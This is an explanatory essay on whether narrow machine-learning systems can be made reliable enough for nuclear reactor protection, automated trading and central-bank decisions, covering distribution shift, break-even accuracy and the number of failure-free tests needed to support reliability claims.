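# Whether Narrow Machine-Learning Systems Can Be Made Trustworthy Enough for Nuclear Safety, Automated Trading and Central-Bank Decisions

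## What is a narrow machine-learning system, and what would it do in these three settings?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples. An algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit a collection of data, so a programmer does not have to write out the steps. Spam filters, speech recognition and product suggestions in online shops work this way. Nuclear engineers, trading firms and central banks (the public institutions that set interest rates) are interested in using the same techniques for work in which a wrong output can do far more harm than a bad product suggestion.

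A narrow machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data and performs a single bounded task, such as telling a healthy pump from a failing one. Whether anyone should rely on such a system in a civil reactor, a market or an interest-rate decision depends partly on how it is built and partly on which task it performs.

### Fitting a model to data

A model in this sense is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Take a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and suppose it has to sort reactor sensor readings. The input is a list of readings from one moment (coolant temperature, pressure, neutron count) and the output is one of two labels, "normal" or "leak". Engineers gather past readings for which they know the right label. They choose a loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is, and an algorithm searches for the parameters that make the average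 loss as small as possible:

average loss = (1/N) × Σ loss( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here N is the number of examples, xᵢ the i-th list of readings, yᵢ its correct label, θ the parameters and f the model.

The algorithm starts from arbitrary parameters and improves them in small steps. At each step it computes the average loss, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce that loss, and adjusts them all a little accordingly. This only works if the loss is smaller for a near miss than for a bad one, so a classifier usually gives a probability. If the record is a leak, a common loss function (the negative logarithm) gives a loss of 0.11 when the model assigns "leak" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when it assigns 0.1.

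A model can have a lower average error and still be less useful. Suppose the engineers have 10,000 records, of which 10 are leaks. A model that answers "normal" every time is wrong in 0.1% of cases and misses every leak. A model that catches all ten leaks and raises fifty false alarms is wrong in 0.5% of cases. If every mistake counts the same, the first model scores better, even though it is useless. Engineers can correct for this by counting a missed leak as, say, a hundred mistakes, but somebody has to choose that number, because it can't be derived from the data.

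A large neural network, a model built from many layers of simple connected units, has millions or billions of parameters, and training rarely brings its loss to zero. Even if it did, a perfect score on the training data would not guarantee a perfect score on new inputs, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies. Mathematical bounds on the error exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

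Developers therefore hold some data back from training. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025) uses 265,000 seconds of operating data collected from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University, between August 2022 and June 2023. Of these, 200,000 seconds served as the record of normal operation, covering 33 runs of about an hour and a half each, with startups, power changes and shutdowns. Sixty per cent went to training, 20% to validation (comparing versions of a model during development) and 20% to the final test. All three parts come from one reactor over the same eleven months, so the test score estimates performance only for similar operation.

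That record contains no faults, which is typical of well-run plants, so it provides no labelled examples of faults for training. The researchers therefore trained the model only on normal operation, so that it would flag departures from it, and created artificial departures to test it. In one kind of test, they took 120 seconds of ordinary operation and spliced in 70 seconds of neutron counts from a real shutdown, with a ten-second transition, to imitate a shutdown that was not happening.

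Supervised learning uses labeled data, and unsupervised learning uses data without labels. In reinforcement learning, the model takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns by trial and error a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Diagnosis and forecasting mostly call for supervised or unsupervised methods. Reinforcement learning is a natural candidate for control and for placing orders in a market.

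### Software written to a specification

Engineers can instead write a rule themselves. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil reactors, publishes a design description in which the reactor shuts down during startup when two of four neutron detectors exceed a fixed value, called the setpoint. Anyone can read that rule and see why it requires two detectors out of four. One detector stuck high cannot shut the plant down by itself, and if one is stuck low, the other three can still trigger a shutdown. An engineer can check the program that implements the rule against the written description.

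Safety engineering developed around written rules of this kind. In the sequence that the National Academies set out, engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, devise safeguards, write safety requirements, and build to those requirements. They then check whether the system meets its specification (verification) and whether a system that meets it is fit for its purpose (validation). A written rule can pass verification and still fail validation if its setpoint is wrong. But the two checks are distinct, and engineers can complete the first.

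The first question has no firm basis when a component is learned. According to the committee, the data specify what correct functioning is, and that specification is always incomplete because no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. Engineers have to assume that the model behaves smoothly between the examples, giving in-between answers to in-between inputs, but the committee adds that some learning algorithms have difficulty doing this. Existing software-safety techniques presuppose a specification, which is a large part of why they do not transfer easily to learned components.

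The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for the fiscal years 2023 to 2027 draws the same line in the regulator's own vocabulary. Automation, for the NRC, means acting on a task by rules that people have laid down in advance, and reactor protection is its example. In an autonomous system, training on data determines both the point at which the system acts and the action it takes. (Readers of newer documents will meet another vocabulary. According to the NRC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, an executive order of September 2026 has the agency replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", for the same systems.)

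### Reliability, trustworthiness and shift

Reliability is the probability that a system does what people require of it, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. The conditions matter because a leak classifier may be very reliable at steady full power but unreliable during startup, and a single reliability figure would hide that difference.

A system is trustworthy if evidence justifies relying on it. Suppose two copies of a classifier are identical, and so equally reliable, but one has ten years of documented trials and the other is new from a developer who kept no records. A plant operator would have grounds to rely only on the first. Some philosophers hold that trustworthiness requires more than well-evidenced reliability, such as a kind of responsibility that a machine may be unable to bear, and that dispute is unresolved.

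Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is usually presented as a safety case, a structured document that supports every safety claim with evidence and reasoning. A system is safe enough when its risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, is below the level society tolerates in that context.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, is the problem that most often undermines assurance for learned systems. The National Academies' committee traces it to three causes. The training data may have covered some of the intended conditions poorly. They may have come from a simulator that departs from reality, a particular worry where the dangerous cases are too rare to record, as reactor accidents are. Or the mix of cases may change. Training lowers the average error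 by accepting worse performance on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases become common.

The National Academies describe a drone-racing controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers altered the track slightly, human champions won easily. The controller still worked as before, but its training fitted only the original track.

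### General models with one job

The large pre-trained models behind chatbots blur the word "narrow" somewhat, because developers train them on enormous collections of text or images and can then adapt one model to many separate tasks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use as a forum, has adapted models in this way. Its *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025) describes how BIS researchers retrained openly available language models on thousands of central-bank speeches and papers, for tasks such as classifying the policy stance of a text. A general model confined to one such job counts as narrow, because the question is still whether it does that job well enough.

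It is harder to assess, though, because restricting the task does not restrict what went into the model. The National Academies' committee notes that the range of conditions such a model covers is more difficult to characterise for safety purposes. An autonomous general agent, which plans its own steps and picks its own tools in pursuit of an open-ended goal, raises further questions that success with narrow systems would not answer, such as what it might attempt outside its task.

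### The jobs in each setting

There are four such tasks in a reactor. Monitoring means noticing that something is wrong. Conventional alarms check each signal against its own setpoint, whereas a learned monitor can look for patterns across many signals. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) reports that a modern reactor system can have up to 2,000 monitored quantities per sampling interval, too many to give each its own model. Diagnosis means identifying what is wrong. *Data-Driven Supervision of a Thermal-Hydraulic Process Towards a Physics-Based Digital Twin* (2026) describes a simple arrangement for a heat-and-flow process outside the nuclear field. A threshold that engineers tuned to the sensors detects that the measurements have shifted. A classifier then takes the control settings U and the measurements Y and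 returns the number n of the parameter that has changed, ψ(U, Y) = n. Combining a written rule with a learned model in this way is common in practice.

Control keeps the plant within its normal range, and protection shuts it down when control has failed. In the plants that the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual* covers, for example, water sprays hold down the pressure of the cooling water during ordinary fluctuations. If a disturbance is too much for the sprays, relief valves open to keep the pressure from reaching the value at which the reactor shuts down. At higher pressures, safety valves open without any signal and hold the pressure below 110% of the design value. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes how the protection system shuts down the reactor. Instruments detect that a limit has been passed, two parallel sets of logic check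 whether enough instruments have detected it, and a signal opens the breakers that release the control rods. Operators call this a trip or scram, and they can also start it by hand.

Trading is similarly divided into prediction, execution and risk limits. Prediction means estimating how a price, or the size of its swings, will change over the next seconds or weeks. Execution means turning a decision to trade into orders. Buying a million shares at once would drive up the price the investor pays, so a program splits the order into small pieces and chooses when and where to send each one. Risk limits cap the size of a position, the losses a strategy may run up and the rate at which it sends orders, and they stop the trading when a cap is reached. They are the closest equivalent in a market to a reactor's protection system. Like a setpoint, they are easy to write down as rules, although the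 estimate of possible loss that a limit refers to may come from a learned model.

Central banks can use machine learning for data cleaning, forecasting and economic analysis. The BIS describes a two-step method for cleaning data, in which a model flags suspicious entries and experts review the flags and feed their verdicts back. Forecasting includes nowcasting, which estimates the present state of the economy before the official figures appear and may draw on hundreds of indicators. In one of the BIS's examples of analysis, a model picks out social-media messages about prices and sorts them by whether they point to higher, lower or unchanged inflation, and the daily balance is used as a gauge of expectations. In another, neural networks divide services inflation into the parts due to inertia, expectations, slack in the economy and pressure from abroad. Setting the interest rate is not among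 the four areas in which the BIS reports that central banks deploy AI, but a model could conceivably do it. Economists have long studied policy rules, which are formulas that map economic conditions to a rate, and a learned function could replace the formula.

### From advice to autonomous action

The NRC's plan sorts uses of AI in nuclear plants into levels by who decides and who acts. The same levels apply fairly well to automated trading and central-bank decisions.

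| Level | Reactor | Trading | Central bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Insight: the model assists people, with no effect on safety or control | Planning routine maintenance | Sorting news for analysts | Flagging errors in reported data |
| 2. Collaboration: the model recommends, a person checks and acts | Diagnosing a fault for the operators | Predicting a price for a trader | Forecasts and analysis for the rate committee |
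| 3. Operation: the model decides and acts, a person supervises | Controlling pressure or power | Executing orders | Setting the rate, subject to a committee's veto |
| 4. Full autonomy: no human intervention | A learned shutdown function | Trading and setting its own risk limits | Setting the rate with no veto |

Level 0 is for plants and processes without AI. Today's reactor protection systems act with no human in the loop, but they belong at Level 0 because people wrote their rules. The scale therefore measures how much of the deciding people have handed to systems that learned from data, not how much is automated.

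The same model can also be used at several levels. The leak classifier could write a line in a maintenance log, advise an operator or shut down the reactor without any change to its parameters, but people would want different evidence before allowing each use. The NRC expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny, although its October 2024 review found the existing rules generally sufficient to accommodate the technology.

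At Levels 2 and 3, how much the human contributes depends on the time available. A rate committee has weeks between meetings and can examine a forecast in detail. A trader watching a program that sends orders within fractions of a second can supervise its limits and running total, but hardly the individual orders. The National Academies' committee cites studies in which people's monitoring of robots broke down as the tasks grew more complex and the robots more numerous. A system classified as Level 3 may therefore operate much like Level 4 on a busy day.

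## Why are frequent errors acceptable in retail recommendation but not in a reactor?

How accurate a model needs to be depends on the harm its mistakes do and the benefit its successes bring. An online shop loses very little when a customer scrolls past a product she doesn't want, so it can profit from a model that is wrong most of the time. Reactor operators can't accept such a model, partly because its worst errors would do more harm and partly because they have fewer ways to find out how often it errs.

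### The break-even accuracy

Suppose a model proposes an action that is correct with probability p. A correct action gains G, a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing changes nothing. The expected value of acting is

pG − (1 − p)L

and this is positive only if

p > L / (G + L)

When a mistake loses as much as a success gains (G = L = 1), the action is worth taking if it is right more than 50% of the time. When a mistake loses ten thousand times as much (G = 1, L = 10,000), the threshold rises to 10,000/10,001, or about 99.99%. If a bad suggestion annoys customers enough to cost a shop a hundredth of what a good one earns, the threshold is about 1%, so the shop still gains overall even if 98 suggestions in 100 are useless.

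Juan Mateos-Garcia, of the British innovation foundation Nesta, derives the same condition in *To err is algorithm* (Robohub, 2017), writing that the odds of being right must exceed the ratio of the penalty to the reward. When the odds are lower, an organisation can decline to act. His example is YouTube, which stopped placing adverts on videos with fewer than ten thousand views, where a correct match earned little and an advert beside an offensive video could cost a lot.

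In a reactor, the formula's high threshold applies to carrying on, not to shutting down. Suppose that running a healthy plant for another hour gains 1 unit compared with shutting it down, while running a failing one loses 10,000. Carrying on is then worthwhile only if the probability that the plant is healthy exceeds 99.99%, so shutting down is the better choice once the probability of a fault passes about 0.01%. A shutdown function can therefore raise many false alarms for every real one and still be worth having, but it must very rarely miss a fault. False alarms still have drawbacks, which is why the two-out-of-four rule exists. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish false alarms from missed faults, a limitation Mateos-Garcia acknowledges in his own model.

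An organisation can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to pay people to check the model. If reviewers check a share k of its decisions and correct every mistake they find, they add k(1 − p)(G + L) per decision, since each correction avoids a loss and earns a gain. If they check every decision of a model that is right 99% of the time, the checking is worth 0.02 per decision when G = L = 1, and about 100 when L is 10,000. Mateos-Garcia assumes here that reviewers never err, which he calls a very strong assumption. He also points out that reviewers have to check decisions one by one, whereas a single improvement to a model applies to millions of them, so the cost of supervision grows fastest where the model makes the most decisions.

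### What a low average error leaves out

The formula treats p as the known probability of being right on this particular occasion, but a test score is an average over many occasions. For a shop, the two are close enough. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, an IBM research report, explain why they can diverge where safety is at stake.

Varshney and Alemzadeh count an undesired outcome as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold of severity. They define risk as the expected cost of harm, calculated from known probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is complete or partial ignorance of those probabilities, for lack of information that someone could in principle obtain. Safety means reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh keep the two separate, whereas some decision theorists would assign a probability to everything and so treat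 uncertainty as a kind of risk.

Training a model addresses only risk. As the number of training examples grows, the average loss approaches the true expected loss, but only if the data distribution doesn't shift, and it often does. Varshney worked on a model that predicted which IBM employees would resign. Some of its most useful inputs reflected contracts that tied staff to IBM for a fixed time after it bought their company, so the model was relying on a pattern that was present in the records but would not hold in future.

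Similar examples can also be missing. If the records contain one employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody like him, the model's prediction for him comes almost entirely from the assumptions built into the learning algorithm. This has little effect on the model's average performance because such cases are rare.

An average error rate is also a poor guide to how a system will perform when people use it only a few times. A model that errs 1% of the time will make about 10,000 mistakes in a million recommendations, give or take a couple of hundred, so the shop's error rate will be close to the one measured in testing. Over ten uses, the same model has about a 90% chance of making no mistakes and a 10% chance of making at least one, which would be an error rate of 10% or more.

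The loss function usually measures error rather than harm. A temperature estimate that is five degrees off has a squared error of 25 both at low power, where it may not matter, and close to a safety limit, where it may matter a great deal.

One remedy that Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss is to give up minimising the average for one assumed mix of conditions, and to minimise the worst shortfall across all the mixes that might arise:

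choose h to minimise max over q of [ R(h, q) − R*(q) ]

Here h is the model, q is the unknown mix of conditions, R(h, q) is the model's expected error under that mix, and R*(q) is the lowest expected error that someone who knew the mix in advance could achieve.

Suppose model A errs in 1% of cases at steady power and 40% during startup, while model B errs in 3% of cases in both. If startups make up 1% of the records, A averages 1.4% and B averages 3%, so ordinary training would favour A. But if the model is used only during startups, A does 37 percentage points worse than B, whereas B never does more than 2 points worse than A. The worst-case rule therefore selects B. The rule can't account for conditions that nobody thought to include in q, so it reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

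### Two types of application

Varshney and Alemzadeh sort applications into two types. In Type A, errors can seriously harm people within a short time, and there are many sources of epistemic uncertainty. Their examples are medical robots, autonomous cars, power grids, loan approval and prison sentencing. In Type B, errors do less damage, and any serious harm is distant and hypothetical. They argue that minimising the average error is enough for Type B applications, which include web advertising, media recommendation and spam filtering.

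They see no reason in advance why errors with serious consequences should go together with scarce knowledge, but find that they usually do. A web advertiser can train on billions of data points and measure performance over millions or billions of clicks. It can also run A/B tests, showing different versions of a page to randomly chosen users and comparing the results. A Type A system often makes only a few predictions, and its training data may not represent the cases it will handle.

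The uses that need the most evidence tend to be the ones where evidence is hardest to get, because it is easier to experiment where errors do little harm. A shop can test an odd suggestion on ten thousand customers, but nobody can test a doubtful reactor shutdown rule on that many real accidents.

### The gap between two professions

The National Academies committee describes a "safety gap" between the people who build models and the people who engineer safe systems. The best algorithm that the committee cites correctly classifies 97.0% of images on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. Its 3% error rate is thirty million times higher than one in a billion, a common baseline for safety-critical systems with an algorithmic component. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot reach that baseline alone, so engineers have to design systems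 that are more reliable than the learned parts inside them.

The comparison is rough because one misread image in a video stream may not cause a crash, and performance on photographs is a poor guide to performance on pressure readings. Some safety functions also don't need the strictest target. Engineers commonly grade them on a scale of four integrity levels, and the National Academies suggest the lowest for traffic lights at a junction and the highest for an aircraft's electronic flight controls. Still, the gap is seven orders of magnitude, so it would remain large after correcting for these differences.

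Much of the gap comes from the different working habits of machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports a discussion among committee members. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, the committee's chair, added that safety engineers restrict the domain until they reach the performance they need, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that generalises to every environment.

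Dietterich also observed that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business. Sales records work very well for a shop because they describe the customers it will go on serving, but a power plant's records contain hardly any faults, so they make poor training data.

The committee wants developers to list the scenarios a system may face, set a separate error target for each according to the harm that could follow, and collect data until the model meets every target. Training could then no longer improve the average by doing worse on rare cases. The committee wrote from knowledge as of the end of 2024, but the New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (2026) agrees with it and judges that today's general-purpose models still cannot meet the standard for safety-critical use. The institute is a think tank arguing for $1.5 billion of public research money, so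 it has some interest in describing the problem as unsolved.

### Recommendation beside the three settings

The National Academies limit "safety" to physical harm to people, property and the environment. That definition covers reactor control and emergency shutdown but not a ruinous trade or a badly judged interest rate, so the one-in-a-billion baseline doesn't automatically apply to finance. Comparing these uses on the features that make errors tolerable in retail recommendation is more useful.

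| | Shop recommendation | Reactor protection | Automated trading | Interest-rate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | A missed sale | Lost output after a needless shutdown; at worst, core damage after a missed fault | From pennies to the firm's capital | Avoidable inflation or unemployment across an economy |
| Reversibility | The customer ignores it | Operators can restart the plant but can't undo core damage | The firm can usually sell a bad position, at a loss | The bank can change the rate but can't restore lost output |
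| Speed of feedback | Seconds to days | Fast for a needless shutdown; a hidden weakness may show only in an emergency | Milliseconds to months | A year or more, mixed with other causes |
| Number of trials | Millions a day | Very few real emergencies | Thousands a day, but few crises | About eight a year |
| Correlation between errors | Mostly low | High if backup channels share a model or its data | High under stress, within a firm and between firms | High: a wrong view of the economy can last for many meetings |
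| Does the environment react? | Slowly, as tastes change and sellers game the ranking | The physics does not, though equipment ages | Yes, as rivals adapt | Yes, as markets, firms and households anticipate the bank |

A reactor has one advantage over a market or an economy because neutrons, unlike people, do not change their behaviour in response to being modelled. Mateos-Garcia mentions Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from web searches and failed when people began to search differently. He expects models to lose accuracy as they make more decisions, because they are applied to stranger cases and people have more reason to game them. This is his prior belief, not a finding, but it is plausible for trading, where other people profit from working out what a model will do.

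Trading looks most like recommendation because it has many trials and quick feedback, but it differs in how its errors are correlated. Suppose a program makes 10,000 trades a day, gains 1 unit on each good trade, loses 50 on each bad one, and is wrong 1% of the time. The break-even accuracy is 50/51, or about 98%, so the program should make an average of 4,900 units a day. If the errors are independent, about a hundred trades go wrong each day, and each day's profit should be close to that average.

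Now suppose the errors share a cause, so that every trade is right on 99 days and wrong on the hundredth. The error rate is still 1% and the average profit is still 4,900 a day, but on the hundredth day the firm loses 500,000. If it holds less capital than that, it may fail before later profits can make up the loss. Mateos-Garcia states that his analysis assumes independent decisions. When many firms' programs fail together, the losses can spread well beyond any one firm.

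Interest-rate decisions are much rarer than trades. The committee of a large central bank makes about eighty in a decade, most under similar conditions, and nobody sees what would have happened at a different rate. Even a long record of these decisions would be weak evidence of how a model would perform in a crisis.

### Where the distinction fails

The contrast between harmless recommendations and dangerous reactors is useful but too simple, because recommendations can also do harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider a biased system that shows someone adverts for lower-paid jobs and so leaves her worse off years later. They decline to call this a safety issue because the harm is delayed and hypothetical. That seems too hasty, since harms that no one notices can add up. If each suggestion does a thousandth of a unit of harm, a million suggestions a day do a thousand units.

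The break-even formula can in principle include such losses, but a company will normally count only its own in L. Mateos-Garcia argues for keeping people to check even low-stakes systems because the penalties for errors may arrive late, be hard to measure or fall on outsiders. His examples are false news stories that algorithms failed to tell from real ones, and YouTube adverts whose accumulated harm became clear only when brands found them beside hate videos. Errors in a system that influences what millions of people read may do harm, unlike a poor shoe recommendation.

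Financial losses are harder to classify. Varshney and Alemzadeh list them among the less serious consequences typical of Type B, which would put automated trading in the same category as spam filtering. That category does not suit a market crash. It also seems inconsistent with their placing loan approval in Type A, since a refused loan is a financial loss to the person who needed it. Their definition of harm works better than their examples because it depends on how severely people are affected, whatever form the harm takes. By that test, a crash that wipes out pensions is a harm, but a trading firm's ordinary daily loss is not. Interest-rate decisions need one further adjustment, because the effects of a bad decision take a year or more to arrive and so are not "near term", even though they are not hypothetical.

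Frequent errors are acceptable in many jobs inside a nuclear plant or a central bank, so the distinction also misleads if people apply it to whole institutions. For example, a model might flag suspicious entries in the data that banks report. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to check a flag, and catching a real error early saves five hours of later work. A correct flag saves a net 295 minutes and a false one wastes 5, so flagging saves time overall if more than one flag in sixty is correct. Sorting routine maintenance notes at a nuclear plant is much the same.

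Mateos-Garcia suggests that organisations try out new algorithms in undemanding settings before moving the improved versions to high-stakes work. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but it gives much weaker evidence that the method will be reliable in the new job. Even a long record of catching typing errors in bank data involves different inputs and less serious mistakes than diagnosing a leak would. Even for the bank data, the one-in-sixty figure covers only the entries that the model flags. If the analysts stop checking the others, they also need to know how many errors the model misses and how much harm those errors do.

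## How much testing would show that a model is reliable enough?

Even a perfect test score leaves some doubt, because an unreliable model can pass a short test by luck. The number of tests engineers need depends on how rare failures must be and how sure they want to be.

### Targets for reactor protection

A protection system rarely has to act, so its reliability is usually measured by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when a dangerous condition arises. A shutdown function with a probability of 0.001 will miss, on average, one dangerous condition in a thousand. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends this measure for emergency shutdown systems, and a rate of failures over time for systems that control a process continuously. A learned shutdown function would therefore need a different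 kind of reliability target from a learned pressure controller.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives figures for software in general in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for its inspectors. Under the guide, a plant operator should not claim a probability of failure on demand much below 0.3 for a software-based system without a robust justification. The lowest probability the guide considers justifiable for a single computer-based safety system is 0.0001, or one failure in ten thousand demands. ONR allows for a lower figure if software engineering improves.

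The protection of a whole reactor may have to be far better than that. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a short review of their earlier paper, gives the target for Sizewell B, a British power station, as one failure in ten million demands, and for the proposed UK EPR reactor as one in a billion. With a limit of 0.0001 on each computer-based system, designers can reach these targets only by combining several systems. When the most important safety functions need different kinds of systems and one uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without one.

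### The number of failure-free tests

Let p be the probability of failure on demand. A model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers want n to be large enough that a model with a failure probability of p or worse would be unlikely to pass them all. If C is the confidence they want, they can tolerate a chance of at most 1 − C of passing such a model by luck:

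(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and C = 95%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,995 tests. For p = 0.0001 and C = 99%, it is 46,050, which ONR rounds to about 46,000. ONR says that about 7,000 tests would be enough for the same p at 50% confidence, a level that may be appropriate for best estimates in a plant's overall risk model.

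A confidence of 99% means that a model worse than the target would have had less than a 1% chance of passing. It does not mean that the model has a 99% chance of being good enough. At 95% confidence n is roughly 3/p, and at 99% it is roughly 4.6/p. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more tests, while a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

ONR sorts systems into three classes by the importance of their safety functions, with class 1 the most important. The last column of this table gives the formula's result for the best claim in each class.

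| Class | Claim ONR initially accepts | Best claim, with a stronger case | Failure-free tests for the best claim, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 46,050 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 4,603 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 459 |

When ONR assessed the UK EPR, the companies behind the design, EDF and Areva, proposed 5,000 tests on the protection equipment itself and offered to look into 50,000 on a simulator as a research activity. ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* records that the regulator still expected 50,000. At 99% confidence, 5,000 failure-free tests support a claim that the probability of failure per demand is below about 0.0009. With 50,000, the figure is about 0.00009, so only the 50,000 tests would support a claim of 0.0001.

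METR, a research organisation that evaluates general AI models, uses much lower reliability levels. Its 2026 measurements give the length of task that a model can complete 50% or 80% of the time. Five successes in a row are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a success rate is above 50%, and fourteen are enough for 80%. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has a failure probability of 0.2, which is 2,000 times ONR's best claim for a single system, 0.0001. These levels suit METR's purpose of tracking how capable models are, but completing longer tasks 80% of the time does not show that a model is any closer to completing a short one 99.99% of the time.

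### What the formula assumes

The tests have to be independent. A thousand consecutive readings from one simulated leak are closer to one test than to a thousand, because a model that recognises the leak in one reading will probably recognise it in the next. ONR also wants every test to start with the system in the same state, so that no test affects another.

Test cases must also occur in the same proportions as in real use. A model might never fail at steady power but miss 5% of faults during startup. If startups make up 10% of real demands, its true failure probability is 0.005. With the same proportion of startups in testing, it would have almost no chance of passing all 2,995 tests. If startups make up only 1% of the tests, its failure probability in testing falls to 0.0005, and its chance of passing them all rises to 22%.

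Finally, a person or a program has to judge correctly whether the model passed each test. If the judge misses half of the failures at random, engineers need about twice as many tests to support the same claim. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the model, perhaps because both rely on the same faulty simulator, more tests do not help.

Faster computers have made this last problem more important. Littlewood and Strigini point out in their 2011 review that engineers can now run very long tests on simulated equipment, and that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the judge can be trusted. An assessor who thinks there is a 2% chance that the simulator hides the model's failures cannot become 99% confident in the model by running more tests in that simulator.

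### The classic limits

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper asks what anyone can conclude from a period without failures. They treat failures as arriving at random at an unknown constant rate, and model an observer who starts with no opinion about that rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will run for another t hours without one is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

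Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, there is therefore only a 50% chance of another thousand without one, and about a 9% chance of another ten thousand. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing first.

Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. In data Littlewood and Strigini analyse from a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 units of running time to 1,054 between the 40th failure and the 130th. Total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364 over the same period, so nearly twelve times the testing brought less than a fourfold improvement. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in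 which about a third of the faults each produced an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers with a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait 114 years.

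Combining several less reliable programs could greatly reduce the testing needed if they failed independently, but engineers can't show independence by testing. Suppose three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system takes a majority vote. It fails only when at least two are wrong together. If failures are independent, the probability of this is about 3p², where p is the chance that one program fails. That is three in a trillion, and engineers would need to test each program only to one in a million. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a thousand times higher, testers could run the system for a century and would most likely see no joint failure.

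An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, also gives direct evidence against independence. Twenty-seven versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Models that share training data can also fail together because anything missing from the data is missing for all of them.

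Littlewood and Strigini say in 2011 that the lowest number anyone can justify claiming depends on the system, the evidence available about it, and what people know about similar systems, and that it changes as technology does. These papers do not prove any fixed limit, though Littlewood and Strigini complain that even sympathetic readers credit them with a hard one of 0.0001 or 0.00001.

### Using what is known beforehand

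Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how carefully its makers built it. Regulators want that kind of evidence too. According to a common position of nuclear regulators, published by ONR, it is widely accepted that assessing software takes more than checking and testing the finished product. That leaves the question of how much of the testing this other evidence can replace.

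Bayesian statistics offers one answer. Before testing, an assessor writes down how probable she thinks each failure rate is. This is her prior, and she updates it with the test results. For very strict targets, though, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe it before testing starts.

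Conservative Bayesian inference limits how much the assessor has to assume. She states only the part of the prior that she can defend, and takes the worst case for the rest. Say she gives a probability θ that the model's failure probability is no higher than some small value ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a larger value p. In the worst case consistent with her statement, θ sits exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ sits just above p, where the model is unacceptable but hardest to catch. After n failure-free tests, her confidence that the model meets the target is at least

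θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.001, she reaches 95% after 830 tests instead of 2,995. With θ = 0.5 she needs 3,270, so a weak prior saves nothing. (The two kinds of confidence aren't quite the same thing. Hers is a probability that the model meets the target, given her prior, which the earlier formula did not provide.)

The saving depends on the 90% being justified. If the evidence justified only 60%, the same 830 tests would leave her 76% confident, not 95%. A single failure would reduce the confidence she can guarantee to zero, because all of her 90% might have rested on the possibility that the model never fails, which the failure rules out.

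For written software, the 90% might come from good development practice and analysis of the code. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini describe this as evidence that the program may contain no faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. There is no obvious equivalent for a neural network that learned its behaviour from incomplete data, since nobody expects it to be right on every possible input.

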